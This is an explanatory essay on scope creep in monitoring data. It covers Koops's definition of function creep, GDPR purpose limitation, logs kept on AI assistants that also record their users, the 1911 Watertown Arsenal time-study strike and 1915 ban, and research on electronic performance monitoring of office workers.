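# Scope creep in the data that AI oversight and management systems collect

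## What scope creep is and how to recognise it

Scope creep is the gradual growth of a monitoring system beyond its stated purpose. The stated purpose is the reason for collecting data that an organisation gave to the people it monitors, or that legislators wrote into law, when collection began. A system introduced to measure one thing may, some years later, measure several. Privacy scholars usually call this function creep. It occurs in workplaces, where employers record how people do their jobs and increasingly let software assign and judge the work. It also occurs in the oversight of AI, where companies record what their models do and what users type into them.

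Scope creep happens partly because the same data can serve more than one purpose. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work* (Molnar, 2025), a review for Ontario's privacy commissioner, lists what a key-card system can hold: a unique number for each card, the time, the reader's location and sometimes other personal data about the cardholder. A security guard can use these entries to find out who entered a storeroom, and a manager can use them to find out who came in late, with no new equipment and at almost no cost. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who argues that the techniques that predict which customers will switch phone company also serve for tracking terrorists, and that this convergence makes function creep "all but irresistible".

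Cheap reuse can't be the whole story, though, because people reuse data all the time with everyone's knowledge and nobody calls it creep.

### Koops's definition

Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but none had analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Koops defines the term as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

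A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The entry on *function creep* in a digital-ethics glossary from Utrecht gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails, although someone could also crush a skull with it. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does. Adding a second security camera at the same entrance only extends what the system already does. If managers start using the footage to discipline staff for long smoking breaks, the security system becomes a means of supervision.

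"Imperceptibly" means that people have trouble noticing the transformation as it happens. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the change seems linear, and people see a difference in kind only when they compare the start with the end. The glossary entry cites research by Dahl and Sætnan on forensic DNA databases in the UK and Norway, whose title begins "It all happened so slowly". Authorities widened the uses of those databases in the name of security, which, among other effects, challenged the presumption of innocence and led citizens to learn of relatives they had not known about.

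"Contestable" means that people could reasonably dispute whether the new activity belongs to the system. The word "therewith" ties the dispute to the invisibility. Nobody argued about the change at the time because nobody recognised that there was something to argue about. Koops also uses this point to separate creep from innovation. In the abstract for a Tilburg University *TILT seminar* on the paper, Koops is concerned partly about the change itself and partly about the failure to acknowledge it as one that needs discussion.

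A change that is decided openly is therefore not scope creep. Suppose a parliament debates whether to open a vehicle register to the police, and votes to do it. Critics may think the new use is terrible, but they know what they are opposing and whom to vote out. Scope creep deprives them of that chance to oppose the change. The change can still have good results, and a defence of it might have succeeded, but somebody should have had to make that defence.

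The word "imperceptible" is hard to apply because it depends on who is observing. A manager who orders a new report from the door records knows about the change, but the people in the records may not. A sentence added to a long privacy policy falls in between, because the company has disclosed the change but hardly anyone has seen it. The plainer definition, expansion beyond the original purpose, covers all of these cases, as well as growth that everyone knew about. It is useful for finding possible cases, and Koops's definition then helps in asking who knew and whether anyone had a chance to object.

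In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that definitions of this sort treat creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems normally operate, and that those with power over a system decide what counts as its correct use. Kornweitz adds that harm can occur without any change in the processing. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared government retribution, even though the programme maintained that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' data. The point about power is strong, and it applies directly to workplaces, where the employer defines the purpose. But an employer's promise about how it will use data still holds when the software allows other uses.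 If an employer told staff that door records were only for security, anyone with the facts can check whether that stayed true.

The nine cases that follow, which run from a US arsenal in 1911 to Meta and OpenAI in 2026, cannot show whether scope creep is the norm. They were chosen because they are documented, which could make creep look more or less common than it is. Systems that kept to their original purpose rarely make news, and few records exist of any that secretly expanded beyond it.

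### Six ways a system can grow

A monitoring system can collect more kinds of data, cover more people or places, or keep its records longer before deleting them. The organisation that runs it can also use the records for new purposes, share them with new recipients, or attach heavier consequences to them.

All six can happen to something as dull as a door. The following example is hypothetical. A company installs badge readers at its laboratory and tells staff that they are there to keep intruders out. Over four years it makes these changes:

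| What grows | At installation | Four years later | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data | Card number, door, time of entry | Also time of exit and a photograph | In a fire drill nobody knew who was still inside; staff were lending each other cards |
| People and places | Laboratory staff, outer doors | All staff, cleaners and contractors, at every office and on inner doors | One card for everything is simpler |
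| Retention period | 30 days | Two years | The company discovered a theft after it had deleted the entries |
| Uses | Keeping intruders out | Planning desk space; checking who comes in three days a week | Rent is high, and the attendance rule needed a check |
| Recipients | Two security guards | Also line managers, human resources and an analytics firm | Managers asked for weekly figures |
| Consequences | A guard turns a stranger away | Low attendance cuts a bonus and can lead to dismissal | Staff ignored a rule that had no penalty |

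Each of these reasons is reasonable, and the one about the fire drill is excellent. The company could truthfully have described each change as an adjustment to the badge system. Only the attendance check clearly changed the system's purpose, from controlling doors to judging employees, and by then everything the check needed was already in place. The longer retention period hurt nobody when it began, but once human resources thought of counting office days, it had two years of entries from people who had no idea that anyone would count them. The penalties required no additional data, so an auditor who looked only at what the badge readers collect would have missed the change that matters most to staff.

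Recognising creep therefore requires a dated record of where the system started on all six points. Without one, each new manager treats the system's current state as the starting point.

### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains rules aimed at much of this. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purposes require.

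Molnar's survey of monitoring software includes an example of minimisation. Some programs log every keystroke, including passwords and private messages, while others record only that someone is using the keyboard. An employer who just wants to know whether a workstation is in use does not need the passwords or messages.

All three rules depend on the stated purpose, and a vague enough purpose would justify almost anything. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's independent advisory body on data protection, warned in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) that a test which only compared written wording would encourage organisations to draft purposes in legalistic terms that left room for later uses. It preferred to look at how people would understand the purpose in context.

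Purpose limitation allows some secondary use, meaning use of data for a purpose other than the one the organisation collected them for. As the Working Party pointed out, legislators chose a double negative: further use must not be *incompatible*. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. The person's consent can permit a new purpose, and so can a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives. In all other cases, the organisation must weigh the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which lists five but is not exhaustive. The hypothetical company's attendance check is a suitable example for applying these factors.

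The company first checks whether the new purpose is linked to the old one. In one of the Working Party's examples, a government department keeps employees' security-clearance certificates so that auditors can confirm that the checks took place. The audit follows from the original purpose. Counting the days employees spend in the office has no such link to keeping intruders out.

The next factor is the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned. In *Case C-77/21 Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU quoted the GDPR's explanatory recital, which includes people's reasonable expectations in this context. The Working Party also considered the balance of power and how freely people could refuse. An employee who must swipe a card to reach a desk has no real choice, which calls for a stricter assessment.

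The nature of the data matters too. Article 9 gives special protection to data that reveal, among other things, health, religious belief or trade union membership. A list of door openings can reveal some of these if one of the doors leads to a prayer room or a nurse's office. The Working Party similarly observed that buying a can of beer is no secret, but a shopper may well object to what an analyst infers from a year of supermarket purchases.

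The next factor is the possible consequences, good and bad, for the people concerned. The Working Party included distress at losing control of personal information as well as more tangible harm. Here the company proposes to cut pay and dismiss people, so this factor weighs heavily against the company.

Finally, safeguards can make up for weakness on other factors. The GDPR mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The Working Party added aggregation and other measures that prevent anyone from using the data to make decisions about individuals. Such measures could justify the company's desk planning, which needs only the number of people on each floor at each hour, but not the attendance check, whose purpose is to identify individuals.

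The check would very probably fail. The Working Party considered a similar case, in which a bus company makes drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift and secretly uses the recorded times to see who arrived late. It found a "strong indication" of incompatibility. Its later example of a secured data centre is even closer to the badge readers. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports in *Article 29 Working Party issues new opinion on data processing at work* (2017) that the employer in this example should not use access records to evaluate the performance of the people who work inside.

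These are easy cases, and the test has weaknesses. It yields no score, so two honest people can weigh the same factors and disagree. The organisation that wants the new use makes the first assessment, and a regulator may never see it, although regulators have applied the GDPR to workplace monitoring at Amazon and H&M. The test also applies mainly to data the organisation already holds. A company that announces a second purpose before it starts collecting data for both can satisfy purpose limitation much more easily, though it must still show a legal basis and collect no more than it needs.

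The text of the GDPR may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data as they enter negotiations on the final law.

### AI monitors and AI-monitoring tools

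With AI systems, it is easy to confuse who or what is being observed. An AI monitor is an AI system that watches people or their messages. Molnar describes software that analyses workplace chat for keywords, sentiment, security risks and breaches of company rules. This software is an AI monitor if an AI model does the analysis. An AI-monitoring tool records what an AI system does. A company might use one to log every answer from its customer-service chatbot, or every file its coding assistant opens and edits.

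A tool built to monitor an AI system also records the people who use it, because the system's output makes little sense without the input. An engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gave dangerous advice has to read the user's question, which may contain a diagnosis or an account of a quarrel with a boss. If the log also holds the user's account name and the time, which help in tracing a fault, anyone with access can work out how often a given employee used the assistant, at what hours and for what.

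Employees who would object at once to a keystroke logger may never think of a log kept to check on an AI system as a record of themselves. That makes growth in the log's uses hard to notice, as Koops's definition requires. Data minimisation helps only up to a point. For billing, a company can make do with telemetry, the counts, timings and error reports that software automatically sends about its own use. But to investigate harmful answers, it needs the conversations, which are the most revealing part. If it then runs an AI classifier over those conversations to find dangerous users, the company is monitoring its customers with records it began keeping to check on its AI.

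## Time study at the Watertown Arsenal, 1911 to 1949

The Watertown Arsenal was a US Army factory near Boston that made carriages for coastal guns. In 1911 its managers were timing workers with a stopwatch, under a system that the engineer Frederick Taylor had developed in the steel industry and called scientific management. Taylor presented time study as a way to find better methods of work and fair rates of pay. Managers also used the measurements to set the pace they expected and the size of a worker's bonus, and one man lost his job after refusing to be timed. The arsenal shows how many purposes a single measurement can serve, though it isn't a clear case of scope creep in Koops's sense, because nobody hid the link between timing and pay. The episode led Congress to impose a limit on time study that lasted until 1949.

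### How a stopwatch set a wage

Taylor began timing jobs in about 1883 at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor* (2025), he was convinced that the machinists could double or triple their output. They held back because they had learned that an employer who saw high output would cut the rate per piece. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903), a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, attributes such slow work chiefly to the workers' wish to keep employers from knowing how fast they could do the job, and it proposes accurate time study as the remedy. Knowledge of the true speed was therefore useful in bargaining even before anyone used it to set wages, and time study gave that knowledge to management.

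A time-study man divided a job into elements, such as clamping a casting or setting a tool, and timed each with a stopwatch over several repetitions. He dropped motions he thought useless, chose a standard time for each element, and added up these times plus an allowance. Management offered a bonus to anyone who finished within the total. The worker received an instruction sheet listing the operations in order, with a time for each.

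Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915) gives the pay formula used at Watertown. The arsenal added two-thirds to the stopwatch time, so a job timed at 30 minutes was allowed 50. A worker received half a minute's extra pay for every minute he saved out of the 50, and he still got his ordinary day rate if he took longer.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A machinist earns 30 cents an hour, or half a cent a minute, and finishes four castings of the same kind while a time-study man times the work.

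| Element | Four readings, in minutes | Fastest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the casting and clamp it | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Set the tool | 3, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine makes the cut | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Unclamp, measure and clean | 6, 8, 9, 13 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | | 30 | 36 |
| Allowed time (total plus two-thirds) | | 50 | 60 |

Suppose the machinist then works at his average speed of 36 minutes, for which his day rate is 18 cents. If the time-study man has chosen the fastest readings, the machinist saves 14 of the 50 minutes allowed and earns seven minutes' extra pay, or 3.5 cents, which adds about 19 per cent to his wage. If the time-study man has chosen the averages, the machinist saves 24 of the 60 minutes allowed and earns an extra 6 cents, or a third of his wage, for working at the same speed. To earn that third under the stricter standard, he would have to match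 his fastest reading on every element in a single run, which he may never have done.

Besides choosing which readings to use, somebody had to decide which worker to time, which pauses were rest and which were idleness, and how large the allowance should be. These judgements could greatly affect the result, as Taylor's most famous study shows. Invention & Technology's *Automating The Worker* recounts how Taylor's assistants timed labourers loading iron onto railway cars at Bethlehem Steel. The men averaged 12.5 tons a day, and Taylor concluded that a "first-class" man should load between 47 and 48. Unlike the average, which could be measured, Taylor's figure depended on what he thought a first-class man was and how much rest such a man needed.

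Taylor also arrived at the size of the bonus without timing. He told Congress that he had offered groups of men different premiums for six months each. At 15 per cent almost all of them asked to go back to their old conditions, at 25 per cent more than half stayed with the new ones, and at 35 per cent, as he remembered it, everyone did. Taylor called this a scientific experiment. Drury replied that it was a scientific way of bargaining, since it found the lowest sum for which people would cheerfully do much more valuable work. Drury's description seems right, because the experiment measured what workers would accept, not what they were owed.

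### The case for measurement and the unions' reply

Taylor argued that the old rates were worse. Employers set them by guesswork and cut them when workers earned too much, so a sensible worker hid how fast he could work. Taylor thought a measured standard would give both sides a fact they could rely on, and management would have no reason to change it. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) argued that employers and workers had the same true interests, and that the system could deliver both high wages and low labour costs. General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, who had brought the system to Watertown, thought it should even help collective bargaining, because once both sides knew how long a job took, they could negotiate the pay for it.

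The unions denied that the standard was such a fact. According to American Heritage, they argued that it reflected the time-study man's own estimate, or his boss's, of how hard a person ought to work, and that managers could use it to drive people to exhaustion. *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar*, a Swedish essay on the strike (Westlander, 2020), reproduces a list of union objections from 1914 that appeared in a Taylor biography. One was that a system could be scientific and still harm workers. Even an accurate measurement of how fast someone can work does not settle how fast they should. Skilled workers also feared that once managers had split their jobs into simple tasks, cheaper workers would replace them. Taylor conceded that this would happen and thought it desirable.

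Both arguments have merit, but Taylor's depends on employers using the measurements as he intended, and many did not. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, finds that many machine-shop owners introduced time study with incentive pay to raise output and draw their employees away from trade unions. In an earlier article, *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915* (1974), Nelson concluded that the system in practice bore "only a superficial resemblance" to the one Taylor described. Taylor meant it mainly as a way to coordinate a whole factory, with better tools, planning and supply. He sincerely objected when owners adopted the stopwatch without the rest, but his objection did not help their workers.

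The measurements were also used beyond the workers who had been timed. Nelson reports that in 1895 Taylor hired a colleague, Sanford Thompson, to calculate standard times for various occupations, which they planned to publish and sell to employers. The Link-Belt Company, a Philadelphia machinery maker that used Taylor's system, had as many as 50,000 time studies on file, according to its chairman's testimony in Drury. In the terms of the badge example, these are new recipients and a longer retention period. One machinist's time could help set the pace years later for workers in another shop, where nobody knew how tired that machinist had been.

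### The foundry in August 1911

Carl Barth, one of Taylor's associates, began installing the system at Watertown in June 1909. Drury writes that Barth spent about two years on the plant's machinery and organisation before the arsenal offered its first bonus in May 1911. Dwight Merrick, a time-study man whom Taylor had trained, first timed workers in the machine shop, where nobody protested, and then went to the foundry.

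According to Westlander, who draws on two Taylor biographies, Merrick then timed a moulder named Hendry. Hendry had twenty years' experience and complained that he could not do his job properly with someone standing over him. Merrick decided that Hendry would earn a bonus of a third of his day's pay if he finished a piece every 24 minutes, and no bonus if he took 40. These times fit the arsenal's formula, since 24 minutes plus two-thirds of 24 is 40.

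Hendry said that 40 minutes was too little, and a manager agreed to raise the figure to 50, which was what Hendry had taken before Merrick came. But another moulder had secretly timed Hendry as well and got 44 minutes. At that speed Hendry would have earned no bonus under Merrick's standard and only about 7 per cent under the manager's. His day rate was safe in either case. But the claim that the allowed time was objective no longer held, because two people had timed the same man and got results 20 minutes apart, and a manager had then changed the allowed time by ten minutes in response to a complaint.

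A second experienced moulder thought Merrick, who had never worked in the trade, had made false claims, and refused to be timed. Twenty-four moulders signed a letter to the commanding officer. They called the timing "humiliating" and "un-American in principle" and asked him to stop it at once. The next day the man who had refused quarrelled with Merrick and was dismissed. The other moulders walked out.

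The moulders' strike lasted a little under a week. They had not told their union in Boston beforehand, but it soon heard. Pay was only a small part of the explanation they gave. One said that wherever he turned he found "a man with a watch watching me", and that it would make him too nervous to know what he was doing. They also complained that the standard times took no account of dangerous steps, such as work near molten metal, where a moulder had to slow down, and they disliked how the managers had fixed the time for rest.

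Crozier suspected that the national unions had helped provoke the walkout. Drury records that the American Federation of Labor and the machinists' union had campaigned that spring against the system at another arsenal, Rock Island, and that the machinists' president had issued an alarmist circular. The campaign may have made the moulders more willing to object, but it doesn't explain why they objected to Merrick's numbers in particular. And the machinists at Watertown, whose own union had issued the circular, had let Merrick time them. Taylor blamed insufficient preparation.

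### What the investigations found

On 21 August 1911 the House of Representatives authorised a special committee to investigate. William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official, chaired it, and the other members were the manufacturer William Redfield and the congressman John Tilson. The record of its hearings, *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*, covers 4 October 1911 to 12 February 1912.

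Taylor testified for four days in January 1912. He told the committee that scientific management was "a complete mental revolution" on both sides, not time study, a bonus scheme or any other device. Nelson reads this partly as a defence against criticism that employers had earned by installing the system piecemeal. Wilson kept asking about power. When he asked how a worker could protect himself against the management, Taylor said that he could refuse to work at the set pace, and that under his system the two sides were the best of friends. Five months earlier, the arsenal had dismissed a man for a much smaller refusal. Copley's biography, *Frederick W. Taylor* (1923), opens with an exchange in which Wilson asked whether the desire for profit would lead employers to enforce the golden rule voluntarily. "If they had any sense, they would," Taylor answered. When the committee asked how he worked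 out the allowance for delays, he said only that it took a very careful study, which gave a worker nothing that he could check.

Wilson's seven-page *Report* (1912) found that the systems were too new for the committee to determine their effect on health and pay, and recommended no legislation. Westlander lists two further conclusions, that managers should introduce the system only by mutual consent and that they should use time studies only to establish how long a task takes. The second amounts to a purpose limitation. It would have allowed Merrick to time Hendry but forbidden anyone to use the result against Hendry.

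The arsenal kept the system, and Crozier published the best evidence for it. He compared the job cards for about sixty jobs done under both the old day work and the premium system, and found that workers produced about two and a half times as much under the premium system. Machinists on premium jobs earned on average 24 per cent above the day rate, and fewer than 4 per cent got no bonus at all. In September 1913 Crozier added that the arsenal had discharged nobody for failing to earn a bonus. These are official figures from the system's sponsor, and the effect of the stopwatch can't be separated from that of Barth's reorganisation of the plant, which took two years before the bonuses began. Output also rose far more than pay did. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the system was wearing workers out and cheating them.

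Most of the arsenal's employees nevertheless petitioned against the system in June 1913. Four days later their unions did too, alleging among other things that the majority of the men were failing in health. Crozier denied this. On nine of ten machine jobs that he said he had picked at random, the machine fed itself for 35 to 80 per cent of the time while the machinist watched. That is a good answer for machinists, but moulders had no such rest. Opinion at the arsenal is hard to establish. In February 1915 the lawyer who had represented the petitioners wrote to a senator that the workmen opposed a ban on time study. A month earlier, employees of the Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia had petitioned to keep the system. Drury thought outsiders or superiors had almost certainly inspired both petitions.

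The other investigation covered private industry. In 1912 Congress had created a Commission on Industrial Relations, with members from employers and organised labour. Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied shops for the commission that used scientific management, with one adviser from each side. He published his conclusions as a book in the autumn of 1915. Hoxie found that the methods and results of time study varied greatly from shop to shop and depended heavily on the judgement of whoever carried it out. An early British textbook, *Efficiency Methods*, described the book as "for the most part very searching criticism". Hoxie's findings supported the unions on the point that mattered most at Watertown, but his book came out after Congress had acted.

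### The ban that Congress chose

Wilson's *Report favoring H. 25305* backed a bill to prohibit stopwatch studies of government employees, and Senator William Borah reported on a parallel bill, S. 6172. Congress eventually imposed the ban through appropriations instead. *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915), which became law on 4 March, bars the use of its funds to pay any officer, foreman or other person in charge of a government employee's work while that person makes a time study of the employee's job or movements, or has one made. It also bars using the funds to pay any bonus on top of regular wages, except for suggestions that improve a government plant. Congress had put the same two prohibitions into the navy's appropriations a day earlier. They took effect on 1 July 1915, after Taylor's death in March.

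The ban had several strengths. It stopped the measurement itself, so nobody had to trust a manager's promise about how he would use the results. It also forbade bonuses, which removed the main reason to measure. It penalised the supervisor, who could lose his pay, and not the worker. The wording was broad, covering a "stop watch or other time-measuring device" and the employee's movements as well as the job.

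That breadth mattered because there were already instruments that recorded more than a stopwatch. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who studied the motions of work as well as its duration, filmed workers with a clock in the picture. Such a film kept the worker's posture, hesitations and face as well as the time, and another manager could watch it years later for a purpose nobody had in mind when it was made. It would very probably have counted as a time study under the Act.

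However, the ban applied only to money in the army and navy acts and to the government's own employees, so a private factory that made guns for the army could still time its workers. Drury judged that the unions' opposition had done little to slow the system's spread outside government service. Officers could also keep Barth's reorganised tool rooms and planning. The Act did not require anyone to destroy the time studies already on file, and nothing in its text stopped a manager from consulting them when he planned work or judged a slow worker. Managers could also count finished pieces without a watch, and employers later monitored typists and data-entry clerks by counting their output.

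With those options open, managers had little need to break the rule. They began complying early; Drury notes that the War Department had started to remove the system before July. It is harder to establish whether managers later found ways around the rule. The main history of the affair, Aitken's *Scientific management in action* (1985, first published in 1960), covers 1908 to 1915 and not the later years.

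A less drastic limit was available. David Van Alstyne, a manager who testified to the Commission on Industrial Relations, had signed an agreement with moulders' and blacksmiths' unions that allowed time standards and bonuses. A demonstrator did the job to establish the time, a committee of workers could object at any time, and Van Alstyne and the head of the union would settle anything the committee and the shop's officials could not. He said nobody ever had to use that last step. This agreement would have met Hendry's complaint, because it gave the moulders a say in the time standard. It would have done less for the man who did not want anyone timing him at all. American Heritage reports that within a few years of Taylor's death most unions had moved towards this kind of solution, asking for a voice in setting the standard instead of an end to time study.

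The government ban continued only because Congress kept renewing it. An appropriations act pays for a single year, so legislators had to put the wording in again each time, as they did in a later navy act, until they dropped it in 1949. On 24 May of that year, Representative John Fogarty introduced *H. R. 4839* (1949), which would have forbidden the navy to pay bonuses or to hire any person or firm to time its employees' jobs. Unlike the yearly provisos, its ban would have stayed in force until Congress repealed it.

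## Keystroke counts and call monitoring, and what research found about their effects

By the 1980s, employers could time office work automatically through the computers that clerks used. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), an early account of the practice by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was based on site visits, surveys and interviews with managers and workers. Psychologists now call the practice electronic performance monitoring and have run dozens of studies of its effects. They have learned a fair amount about how monitoring affects people, but very little about what happens when an employer changes the purpose of the monitoring.

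### What office computers counted

Most of the monitored jobs consisted of a few tasks that a clerk repeated all day. Software counted the keystrokes of data-entry clerks and word-processor operators, which showed supervisors their speed, errors and time spent working. It also timed every call a telephone operator took and every form an insurance claims clerk processed. The Internal Revenue Service employed about 2,300 people to telephone taxpayers who had fallen behind, and its computers logged how long each employee spent on a transaction and how long they were available for work.

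Supervisors also listened to calls, a practice known as service observation. Telephone companies had done this for more than 80 years. On older equipment, a click or a drop in volume could reveal that a supervisor was listening, but most newer equipment was silent, so neither the employee nor the customer could tell.

The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that nobody had reliable figures on how many people this affected. Its estimate of 4 to 6 million office workers came from Alan Westin, a privacy scholar who had studied 110 organisations for the agency. Westin estimated that employers used computer statistics to evaluate between 20 and 35 per cent of clerical staff. Professional and technical workers might add one or two million more. Most of the workers affected were women, since over a third of employed women did clerical work, compared with about 6 per cent of men.

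The estimate counts only workers whose employers used the numbers to judge them. Computers recorded similar numbers for many millions more, but nobody used them that way. One expert in the health insurance industry thought that computers there collected statistics on about 80 per cent of staff, and that employers used them to measure individual performance for only about 20 per cent. Employers could have started evaluating the other 60 per cent without installing much.

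### How a system log became a work record

The data-processing department of a bank in the Midwest installed a "black box" to check that the computer was responding as fast as the department had promised. For every query, the box recorded the time, type, duration, terminal and user. The department sent itemised reports to managers elsewhere in the bank, who found that they could also use them to plan shifts, argue for more staff, and see how long each employee took over a transaction. By the time the agency's researchers interviewed a senior vice president in 1986, at least some departments were using the reports to monitor work.

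This is one of the clearest cases of scope creep from the 1980s. The bank collected no new data, but reports on how well a machine served its users went to new recipients, who used them to track how fast the users worked. Anyone at the bank may never have had to decide whether it should time its staff. The account doesn't cover what the employees knew or whether anyone lost pay or a job over the figures, so it can't show how much harm was done.

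Other systems kept individual records from the start because the equipment needed them to work. An automatic call distributor sends each incoming call to a free telephone, so it must track which employees are talking, waiting or away. A supervisor can use the same data to see how many customers hung up before anyone answered, which is a good reason to hire more people. In a sample report from one vendor's manual, Susannah has taken five calls averaging 120 seconds and Bill has taken four averaging 54. A manager planning next month's staffing needs only the totals. A manager who reads the individual rows will see that Susannah takes more than twice as long per call, but cannot tell from the report whether she is slow or Bill is brusque.

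Telephone records carried a similar risk. Employers kept them to allocate costs and check bills, but a complete list of the numbers someone has dialled also reveals a good deal about their life and contacts. Some observers feared that employers would use the lists to identify whistleblowers or union organisers.

In Norway, Sweden and West Germany, employers generally used electronic monitoring to measure groups rather than individuals. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this chiefly to collective bargaining and to laws on the quality of working life, and found that data privacy laws had not been a major factor.

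### The bill to require notice

US law did not require monitoring to be fair, and most office workers had no union to bargain over it. The agency gave Congress three options: leave the matter to employers and unions for the time being, find out whether monitoring was a health hazard and regulate it if so, or legislate to fill gaps in the law. Under the third option, Congress might let employers collect what they liked about performance but give employees the right to see and correct the records. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* says the agency recommended a "wait and see" approach. That is a little unfair because the agency also gave reasons for acting at once, though Congress did wait.

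Members of Congress tried to regulate electronic monitoring at work. *Is Electronic Monitoring Getting the Plug Pulled?* (Anderson, 1993), an article in a trade journal for security managers, traces the first bill to 1987 and describes the latest two: H.R. 1900, which Representative Pat Williams introduced in April 1993, and a companion bill from Senator Paul Simon. Simon had said that an earlier version would not ban any monitoring and would only require employers to give notice of it. According to ProPublica's *H.R.1900*, the House bill would have set privacy protections for employees and customers and had the Secretary of Labor enforce them. It had 161 cosponsors, more than a third of the House, but only nine were Republicans. The last major action on it came in August 1994, and it never became law.

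Even a duty to give notice would have changed what many employers did. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites a July 1993 study by the magazine *MacWorld*, which found that only 18 per cent of companies that monitored employees' computers told them so in written policies. Thirty years later, notice was more common, but many firms still did not give it. IT Brew's *IT has a tricky, and sometimes uncomfortable, role in employee surveillance* cites a survey by the software company 1E, in which nearly half of IT managers said that their firms did not tell workers that they were monitored, or how.

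Notifying staff would probably not have been enough to prevent what happened at the bank. When the data-processing department installed the black box, it could truthfully have told staff that it was measuring response times. Staff would have had something to object to only if a rule had required a second notice when managers began to time people.

Monitoring spread well beyond clerks. *Workplace Surveillance* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014) reports a 2007 survey of 294 US companies in which 66 per cent monitored internet use and nearly half tracked content, keystrokes and time at the keyboard.

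### Four features of monitoring

"Monitoring" ranges from counting the parcels a whole shift sorts to using software that reads one person's email, but early researchers often treated it as either present or absent. In *EPM 20/20* (2020), Daniel Ravid and three colleagues proposed classifying it by purpose, invasiveness, timing and transparency.

Ravid's group defines purpose as the reason the employer gives for monitoring. That reason may be to appraise performance and prevent losses, usually with rewards or penalties attached, to help people learn, or to support administration and safety, as with a police officer's body camera. The group calls monitoring with no stated reason "surveillance."

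Invasiveness depends partly on what the employer observes. The group ranks thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive targets, then the body and its location, then task performance. Invasiveness also depends on how many things the employer tracks, whether the data identify individuals or only groups, how far the employer limits access and use, and how much control workers have over the process. Synchronicity, the group's term for timing, applies to both collection and feedback. A system can record continuously or occasionally, and it can show people their results while they work or in a monthly summary. Transparency is how much workers know about these monitoring practices.

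The same recorded call can be used for development, when a trainer plays it back to a new employee in private, or for appraisal, when a manager scores it to rank the employee. The classification is useful for describing such differences at any one time, but it has no category for how long an employer keeps data, which mattered a good deal in the door records example.

### How large the effects are

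Agency theory, a branch of economics, predicts that monitoring raises output. An employer can't specify every detail of a job, which leaves leeway that a self-interested employee will use to do less. Monitoring removes that leeway. Theories of stress predict that people may speed up for a while, but that constant pressure with little control wears them down.

An experiment that John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb published in 1995 helps explain why results have been so mixed. Participants entered data into a computer alone, near others, or as members of a cohesive group. The researchers monitored some as individuals and some as groups, and left the rest unmonitored. Highly skilled participants entered more data when monitored, and less skilled participants entered less. This fits an older finding in psychology that an audience helps people with tasks they do well and hinders them with tasks they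 find hard. Stress was lowest among unmonitored participants and members of cohesive groups. If the pattern holds at work, the average effect on output depends on how skilled the employees are, and monitoring slows down new employees, who make the most mistakes.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a conference paper by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), pooled 70 samples from 63 studies. The two overlap because they draw on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be. Both express the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ranges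 below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12), 37 samples | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03), 32 samples |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23), 21 samples | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17), 34 samples |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08), 11 samples | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04), 16 samples |

These effects are small. Imagine an office that monitors half of its staff, where "stressed" means scoring in the upper half for stress and the scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.11, about 54 in every 100 monitored employees would be stressed, compared with 46 in every 100 of the others. With 0.19, the figures would be roughly 58 and 42. The correlation of −0.10 with satisfaction is about as strong as the smaller of the two stress correlations, and the effect on performance is close to zero.

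The conference paper reported one encouraging result for managers, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance. But the group's journal version, published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022 with 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It still found that monitoring raises stress, whatever the monitoring's features.

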